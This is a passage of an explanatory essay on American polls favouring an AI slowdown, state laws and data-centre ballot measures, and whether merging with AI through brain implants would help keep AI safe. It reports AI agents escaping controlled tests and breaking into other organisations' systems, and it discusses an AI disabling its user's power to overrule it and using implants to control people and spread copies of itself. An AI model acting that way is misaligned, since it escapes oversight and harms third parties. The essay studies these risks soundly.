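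The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quoted by Grace, predicted that regulation to slow AI would fail because everyone, including voters, likes technological progress. He seems to have been wrong about the voters. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that as early as August 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The figures come from a YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank.

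The poll most relevant to superhuman AI came out in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the statement, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved it safe. Most people still expected someone to build superhuman AI. Some may have thought a pause would fail, while others may have expected developers to prove their machines safe first.

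The institute campaigns for a ban, so its results are worth comparing with polls by organisations that don't. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a September poll of 1,277 adults by Reuters and Ipsos.

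| Poll | Subject of the question | Cautious answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Pace of AI | Too quick: 63% | About right: 19%; too slow: 2%; not sure: 16% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September (The Straits Times) | Slowing AI development | A good thing: 55% | A bad thing: 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September (The Straits Times) | Which matters more for the United States | Safe, responsible development: 73% | Staying ahead of the world: 23% |
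| AP-NORC, October (Los Angeles Times) | Speed of AI | Too fast: 64% | About right: 27%; too slow: 8% |

Democrats and Republicans disagree less about the pace of AI than about almost any other issue in American politics. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran for The Economist in late May, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly.

But none of these 2026 questions mentions superhuman AI, and a teacher who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about homework. People also dislike AI for many reasons. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. A large minority, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction.

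CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to end. Most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The country could do both only if China slowed down too, or if American companies had a large enough lead to lose some of it. Many people who support a slowdown might therefore oppose one that applied only to Americans.

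### What had slowed AI by late 2026

The clearest slowdowns came from the developers themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. After more incidents, it announced a wider pause in September, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably followed instructions about what it was allowed to do. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

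In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress. Altman agreed with him. Their statements were remarkable because they run competing companies, but keeping a promise to slow down together would be much harder than making one.

In Chalmers's terms, the pauses were disinclination rather than active prevention, since no government ordered them. Public opinion doesn't explain their timing very well. Most voters wanted a slowdown in 2023, but companies kept building more capable systems for three years and paused only after their agents had broken into other people's computers. The public may still have affected how the companies responded, because a company that carried on as usual after such an incident would have looked reckless.

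AI companies' calls for a slowdown may also have influenced public opinion. In the September poll that The Straits Times describes, 69% of people said they had followed the news of those calls. The share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but a change that small could be due to chance.

President Trump has refused to slow AI down, arguing that doing so would give China an advantage, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In September he met technology leaders who, he said, had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In the Los Angeles Times' October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but he hasn't changed his policy.

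States have done more to regulate AI. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law forbids superhuman AI, so companies can obey both and still build the most capable systems they can. The laws may make it easier to restrain companies later, because officials will know more about what the companies are doing. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after several AI companies opposed it. Congress has left states free to regulate AI, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged them from doing so for ten years.

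### Votes against data centres

Voters have done more to bring about restrictions on data centres. On 3 November 2026, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Citizens rather than elected officials proposed more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Technology companies and their allies lost nearly everywhere, although one of the groups opposing data centres says they outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

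Some of the measures are severe. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes one in Kansas that bans data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban lasts ten years unless voters reverse it. At least six places banned all construction. Many other measures are much weaker. Some limit electricity use, typically to 25 megawatts, and others pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have permission.

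Most supporters of these measures were probably not voting about superhuman AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among their concerns. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. If a company supplied its own cheap power and used little water, it might satisfy many of these voters without slowing its AI.

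Even so, a measure can slow AI regardless of why people support it. The National Law Review explains that a limit of about 25 megawatts allows an ordinary data centre but excludes the largest campuses. Developers train their most capable systems on such campuses. The main weakness of a local limit is that a company can build in another town. Limits also make existing data centres more valuable, so a company that already has plenty of computing power may gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

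Rapid growth also shortens the delay that opponents can cause by blocking construction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computing power available for AI would double from 100 units to 200 in a year at a constant growth rate, but opposition delays a quarter of the new construction. Computing power would then reach 175 units by the end of the year, only about ten weeks later than it would have without opposition. To cause a delay of years, opponents would have to block most new construction everywhere companies might go instead.

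Restrictions by whole states would be harder to avoid. Oregon has paused some permits for new and expanded data centres. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that Texas stopped connecting new data centres to its grid while it carried out an energy audit. In the midterms, Texans elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium.

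Slade and colleagues, writing for the workers' advocacy group More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium, including 17 who took seats from the other party. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so many of these candidates might have won anyway. The 47 also make up less than a tenth of Congress.

### Why a majority may not get its way

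Large majorities often fail to change the law. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers. A bill to expand the checks won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60 to proceed. Opponents of gun control cared more about the issue than most supporters did, and were more likely to punish a senator whose vote they disliked.

Opposition to superhuman AI may face a similar problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes research in which voters leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was losing his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but thought there was nothing he could do to control AI.

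AI matters more to voters than it used to. In a poll after the November election, more than half said AI and data centres had been a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to Mother Jones. But this figure combines two subjects, and a politician could respond by lowering electricity bills while leaving AI companies free to build whatever they liked.

People who want regulation also disagree about who should do it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach in December 2025. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults had little faith in government policy on AI. Someone who wants AI to slow down but doesn't trust the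 government may not campaign for a law that gives the government more power.

Companies can use these disagreements. Vox reports that OpenAI called for regulation in public while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. Lobbyists have a better chance in Congress than in a local vote, where the question is usually simple and residents know what a data centre would do to their town. Few people would notice if Congress changed the definition of a dangerous AI system in a long bill. AI companies and their investors have also given money to candidates of both parties in Ohio, and Elon Musk spent $474 million on the 2026 elections. The spending didn't always work, since both candidates Musk preferred in Texas lost, according to Slade and colleagues.

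A president who opposes a slowdown is a more definite obstacle. If Trump vetoed a federal moratorium, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to override the veto. They are far short of that, and his term lasts until January 2029. Attacks on AI companies could make it even harder to win over cautious politicians.

Rivalry with China is his main reason for refusing, and it will probably tempt his successors to refuse too. Grace replies that China could propose a joint slowdown, and that if the United States really would agree, China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk. The American public might support such an agreement, because it would give them the slowdown they want without letting China get ahead. Both governments would still have to accept inspections of their largest data centres, and a country that thought it was winning might prefer to continue.

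The best evidence that public opposition had worked would be a law that made a company cancel or postpone a training run it wanted to do and considered safe. A company's decision to stop after its own agents misbehaved wouldn't count, because it might have stopped without any public pressure. If politicians who had opposed such a law supported it after their colleagues lost seats over the issue, voters could reasonably get much of the credit. The law would also have to remain in force after news coverage had shifted to other topics.

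Texas could provide an earlier, smaller test. Hinojosa may need the state legislature's help to impose her moratorium, and companies would fight it. If she succeeds, researchers could see whether the affected companies train their next models later than planned or build in another state instead.

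## How acceptance or refusal would change the risks

A delay like the one Texas may impose could give researchers time to make superhuman AI safer, or it could let a more careless developer take the lead. Brain implants might help people keep control of AI, or they might give AI access to people's brains.

### Merging as a safety measure

Altman and Musk both fear a contest between humans and machines, and both think merging could prevent it. Altman wants "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. But people fight each other even though they belong to one species. If people and AI systems compete for the same land or electricity, connecting them with electrodes doesn't remove the reason to fight unless it also changes one side's goals.

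The proposal therefore depends on whose goals the machine part would serve. Musk has compared AI to a third layer of the brain. The cortex, which does the reasoning, already spends much of its time satisfying the limbic system, which is involved in hunger and fear. He hopes an AI layer would serve both. But the cortex and the limbic system share a body, so if one starves, the other does too. An AI system could go on running after its user died, and the company that made it might have trained it mainly to keep her paying.

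A blogger, niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, looked for a clear account of how merging would make AI safe and couldn't find one. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. niplav considers several ways a merger might help with it:

- The AI proposes outcomes, and a person signals through the implant how much she would like each one.
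- A person takes over a part of the AI's thinking that might be dangerous, such as long-term planning.
- A person can overrule whatever the AI decides to do.

niplav argues that most proposals for merging with AI amount to faster interaction, which adds no new method of control. Someone who rates outcomes through an implant could also do it with a keyboard, though more slowly. If an implant let a supervisor check an AI system's work twice as fast, she would lose the advantage as soon as the system produced twice as much work.

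Putting a person in charge of planning might be safer, but it would slow the AI down. Suppose an air traffic system needs 1 second to work out an instruction and the controller needs 10 seconds to approve it. Making the system ten times faster would reduce the total only from 11 seconds to 10.1. An airport that let the faster system act alone would get its instructions in a tenth of a second. Its rivals would be tempted to do the same, and competition would then remove the controllers who were supposed to keep the system safe.

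An AI system whose goals conflicted with its user's would have a reason to disable her power to overrule it, because she might use that power to stop it from achieving its goals. niplav concludes that merging would help only if the AI was already aligned or did not pursue its goals as far as it could. In the first case, people would have solved most of the alignment problem before anyone had surgery to merge with an AI.

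Real AI systems may well be less single-minded than that. A person who could follow such a system's reasoning as it happened might spot a bad plan early. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued research on implants for alignment about one and a half times as highly as before, but still valued other work, such as studying how AI systems reach their answers, much more.

In 2025 Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. A slow merger would give little protection against machines that improve quickly.

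Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that a successful merger would itself cause human extinction, because no humans would remain. That is true if "human" means a biological species, but everyone choosing to change without anybody dying would be very different from machines killing everyone. Whether the voluntary change would be a loss depends on what survived it, and Agar and Schneider disagree with Kurzweil about that.

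### Researchers with better brains

Enhancing human intelligence might reduce the danger from AI without merging people with machines, if it produced people clever enough to solve alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless its makers solve alignment first, has proposed halting AI development and using the time to make people smarter. Enhanced people would at least start out with human values, whereas nobody knows how to give an AI system values reliably.

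Nobody has a quick way to raise human intelligence, however. Parents using IVF can already choose among embryos by their genes, but Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that picking the best of ten for intelligence would gain only about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. Better genetic data would raise that figure, but the child would still need time to grow up. An embryo selected in 2027 would not become a 25-year-old researcher until 2053, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects AI to outdo good professionals by 2050.

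Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait. But scientists would have to change many genes in a large share of the brain's cells, and they have no safe way to do that. They also don't know how much the changes would affect a fully grown brain.

Uploading could produce researchers who think faster than biological people and can copy themselves. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map isn't a working mind. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Why not to solve alignment by making superintelligent humans*, one commenter says the usual opinion is that intelligence enhancement is relatively safe but too difficult to achieve before AI arrives.

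Even if enhancement arrived in time, the people building AI would want it too. Suppose alignment needs 30 more years at the present pace, and superhuman AI needs 20. If enhancement doubled everyone's speed, alignment would take 15 years and superhuman AI 10, so alignment would still come too late. niplav makes this point and suggests two ways around it. Enhancement might make people wiser as well as more intelligent, so that fewer of them wanted to build dangerous machines, or a company might supply its enhancement devices only to alignment researchers.

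Neither is very likely. Many of the people building AI are extremely intelligent and know the arguments about its dangers. A company that refused to sell to AI developers would give up some of the richest customers in the world, and a rival could supply them instead. niplav also warns that a small group of greatly enhanced people might become "drunk with power". Yudkowsky's version avoids the race by stopping AI first, but the halt would have to last for decades.

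Implants might help alignment in a more modest way, by recording volunteers' brain activity to give AI systems more information about what people want than their words and clicks provide. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* separates this use from both enhancement and merging. Only the volunteers would need devices, and some might use scanners that require no surgery. However, more data about people's wishes would not make an AI system care about them.

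### What a delay would buy

Refusing implants would not delay superhuman AI, but a ban on building it might. A delay would help if safety research continued while AI did not advance. But some of that research is done on the most capable systems, and a ban on building them would stop it too. Developers might also accumulate computer chips during a pause, then use them all at once when it ended. A limit on data centres would reduce that problem more than a ban on training new models.

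The larger worry is that only careful developers would obey a ban. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful company has an 80% chance of building superhuman AI first and a careless rival has a 20% chance. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% when the careful company is first and 30% when the rival is, the overall risk is 14% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%).

A law that delays both companies gives safety researchers time to cut each company's risk by a fifth, to 8% for the careful company and 24% for its rival, so the overall risk falls to 11.2%. If the law binds only the careful company, the rival gets no extra time and its risk stays at 30%. If the rival's chance of finishing first then rose to 80%, the overall risk would be 25.6%, much higher than with no law.

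Those figures depend on the rival being close behind. If the careful company had a five-year lead, a law could slow it for two years without changing who finished first. The same law might therefore reduce the risk in one year and increase it in another.

Enforcing a worldwide limit would bring its own dangers. In his essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that governments would have to use force anywhere in the world to police software that anyone can copy for free. He sees two alternatives: putting every AI data centre under a global institution or destroying them. He exaggerates what a limited delay would take, at least while inspectors could monitor the largest data centres without policing laptops.

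Delaying superhuman AI could also lead to more deaths, if it would have cured diseases. About 62 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all those deaths, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 83 million people in expectation, enough to justify a delay of roughly sixteen months. People who also count future generations should accept a far longer delay. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that a one-point reduction would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

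### Dangers inside the head

If most people had brain implants, a fault in one popular model could affect millions of people at once. In 2017 American regulators announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers, because a hacker nearby could have changed the heart's pacing or drained the battery. Nobody is known to have been harmed, but patients had to visit a clinic for the update.

The harm a hacker could do to a brain would depend on whether the device only recorded signals or also sent them. niplav thinks an AI system that could send signals to a person's neurons might take control of her and use her to spread copies of itself. People have a lot of practice resisting verbal persuasion, but none resisting signals sent straight to their neurons. Nobody has shown that an implant could control a person so completely, and current devices reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's cells.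 A device that did part of someone's thinking would have to reach far more.

Regulators could allow implants only to record brain activity. That would prevent this kind of takeover, but it would also prevent merging, because the machine could respond only through a screen or speaker. An AI system could still learn a great deal about its user's psychology from the recordings and use it to mislead her.

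Owners would also depend on the manufacturer. Second Sight, an American company, sold retinal implants that gave some blind people limited vision. It stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year, leaving more than 350 people with devices that nobody would repair or upgrade. Someone whose implant held part of her memory would have much more to lose if the manufacturer went bankrupt, and might accept almost any change in the terms of service.

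Employers are already interested in brain signals. Ball mentions headbands that monitor fatigue in people who operate heavy machinery. He also asks what a subpoena or a warrant would mean once companies held records of what people were thinking. Inequality could make the intrusion worse for some people than for others. One employee might pay for an implant that kept her data private, while a colleague who couldn't afford it accepted a free one that sent data to their employer.

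A dictator could use such records more ruthlessly. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed. If the plotters could have read the officers' loyalties from implants, they could have replaced the doubters beforehand. niplav cites an earlier essay that treats brain-computer interfaces as a risk factor for a stable global dictatorship, since nobody could secretly plan to resist it.

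Ordinary laws could deal with many of these problems. Regulators could require an off switch and independent security tests, and courts could refuse to admit brain data as evidence. Such rules would work best in countries where governments already obey the law. People who refused implants would also protect everyone else to some extent, because even a hacker or dictator who controlled every device couldn't control people without implants through one.

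### Losing what matters without a war

People could also lose control of their future without an attack, a hacker or a dictator. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, another essay from 2004, Bostrom describes how competition might remove the things that make human life worth living. He argues against the comforting belief that evolution, having produced us, will keep producing more valuable forms of life.

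One of his two scenarios begins with something much like merging. A person buys a program that does arithmetic better than she can, then one that chooses her words, and later one that manages her affairs. Each purchase makes her more productive, so people who buy the programs do better than those who don't. If the programs aren't conscious, the process could end with an efficient economy in which nobody experiences anything.

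In Bostrom's other scenario, workers are uploaded minds that can copy themselves. Those who spend time on music or friendship earn less, so they can afford less hardware to run copies on. After many rounds of copying, most of the population might do only what he calls "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". These workers might be conscious, but they would have little to enjoy.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) compares such minds to the viral RNA in a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put the RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, and shorter strands copied themselves faster, so after 74 generations it had shrunk from about 4,500 units to 220. Sotala fears that technology will make humour, friendship and separate minds as unnecessary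 to success as the parts the RNA lost.

Spiegelman's dish rewarded only fast copying, but economies have never been that simple. Since 1870, people in many rich countries have become far more productive, and their working hours have roughly halved. However, they won that leisure partly by striking and voting, at a time when employers and governments needed them.

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single authority over the whole world that could limit competition, for example by taxing minds that had given up everything except work. This would be dangerous, since a bad singleton might be impossible to remove, and Sotala expects the remedy to fail anyway. Refusing implants alone wouldn't prevent either scenario, because people who accepted them could outcompete those who refused.

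Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if nobody changed their brains and no AI system tried to seize power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people. American workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even dictators need police who will follow orders. Cultures depend on people too, because ideas that destroy the communities that hold them tend to disappear.

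AI could weaken all of these connections. Companies would replace workers to keep up with their competitors, and governments would come to depend on taxes on AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states funded by oil, which are often less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

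People might grow richer while this happened. If human incomes tripled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, people who had once received all the income would receive 3% of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment could become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy, so that many could no longer afford food or housing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs, and concludes that managing the risk would largely mean making sure those needs are met.

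A government could meet them by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend on the government just as the government stopped depending on them. People without an income would have even less influence, so this doesn't make the payments a mistake. But Ana's pension would be safer if she also had some power that didn't come from the state, such as a share in the companies.

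Merging with AI might keep some people useful for longer. Ball suggests that AI systems could draw on knowledge people can't put into words, such as an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse. Once the systems had acquired that knowledge, though, the nurse's help would no longer be necessary. A country could instead restrict AI so that its people stayed necessary, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had lost the most influence.

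Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people would resist these changes. In his view, accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include the pressures that make the problem worse but leave out the resistance that could stop it. He expects some people to defend AI companies because they depend on them for their living, while others lose their jobs and organise against them. He also argues that the expectation of a technological singularity could cause a sudden upheaval before the technology arrived. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it might redirect AI or stop it altogether.

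Jedlička's examples of resistance had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they struck for almost five months and won a rule that studios could not make them use AI. But the studios needed scripts, and a strike has little force once an employer can do without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but they would have to act while they were still needed.

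### Four combinations

The effects of merging depend on whether anyone builds superhuman AI. If nobody does, people could still merge with weaker AI systems.

| Case | Main danger | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Merging accepted, superhuman AI built | AI gains direct access to the brains of people who are meant to control it | Some people may understand more of what the machines are doing |
| Merging refused, superhuman AI built | People lose their influence because nobody needs their work | AI has no direct access to people's brains |
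| Merging accepted, superhuman AI held back | Governments, employers or hackers control people through their implants | Enhanced researchers have time to work on alignment |
| Merging refused, superhuman AI held back | A careless developer breaks the ban, or enforcing it takes heavy surveillance | People stay necessary while safety research continues |

Most of the dangers that could kill everyone are in the first two rows, so the decision about superhuman AI probably matters more than the one about implants. A lasting dictatorship based on implants could be nearly as bad as extinction, but it would require almost everyone to have an implant.

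### How much merging would have to achieve

The argument for merging as a safety measure depends on how likely merging is to be ready in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone builds superhuman AI and the risk of catastrophe is 30% if people refuse to merge. If they accept, there is a 5% chance that merging will be ready in time, in which case it would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. Accepting would therefore lower the overall risk by 1 point (0.05 × 20), to 29%. If the chance of being ready in time were 50%, accepting would lower the risk by 10 points, to 20%.

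Alexander would say that even 5% is too high, while Kurzweil would probably put the figure above 50%. In either case, a long delay to AI would raise the figure. Altman's and Musk's arguments depend on the 20-point reduction being roughly correct. niplav would put the reduction close to zero unless the AI was already aligned. Agar and Schneider might accept both numbers but still object that people who lost their values or identity in the merger had also suffered a catastrophe.

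De Garis expects the spread of Cyborgs to make a war more likely, and accepting implants would also bring risks of hacking and dictatorship. Suppose these together add 2 percentage points to the overall risk, whether or not merging is ready in time. Accepting implants would then raise the overall risk to 31% if merging had a 5% chance of being ready in time, but lower it to 22% if the chance was 50%. It would reduce the risk only if the chance was above 10%.

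Merging could also raise the risk instead of lowering it. If it made AI harder to control and raised the risk by 20 percentage points, a 50% chance that it would be ready would add 10 points of risk, and a 5% chance would add 1. So Kurzweil's early dates are good news only if Altman and Musk are right that merging would make people safer.

Researchers could start testing that claim without operating on anyone. An implant that doubled a supervisor's speed would be roughly like giving her twice as long to check an AI system's work. Researchers could hide faults in the work, give some supervisors an hour and others two, and count how many more faults the second group found. If the extra hour made little difference, a faster connection to the brain probably wouldn't help much either.
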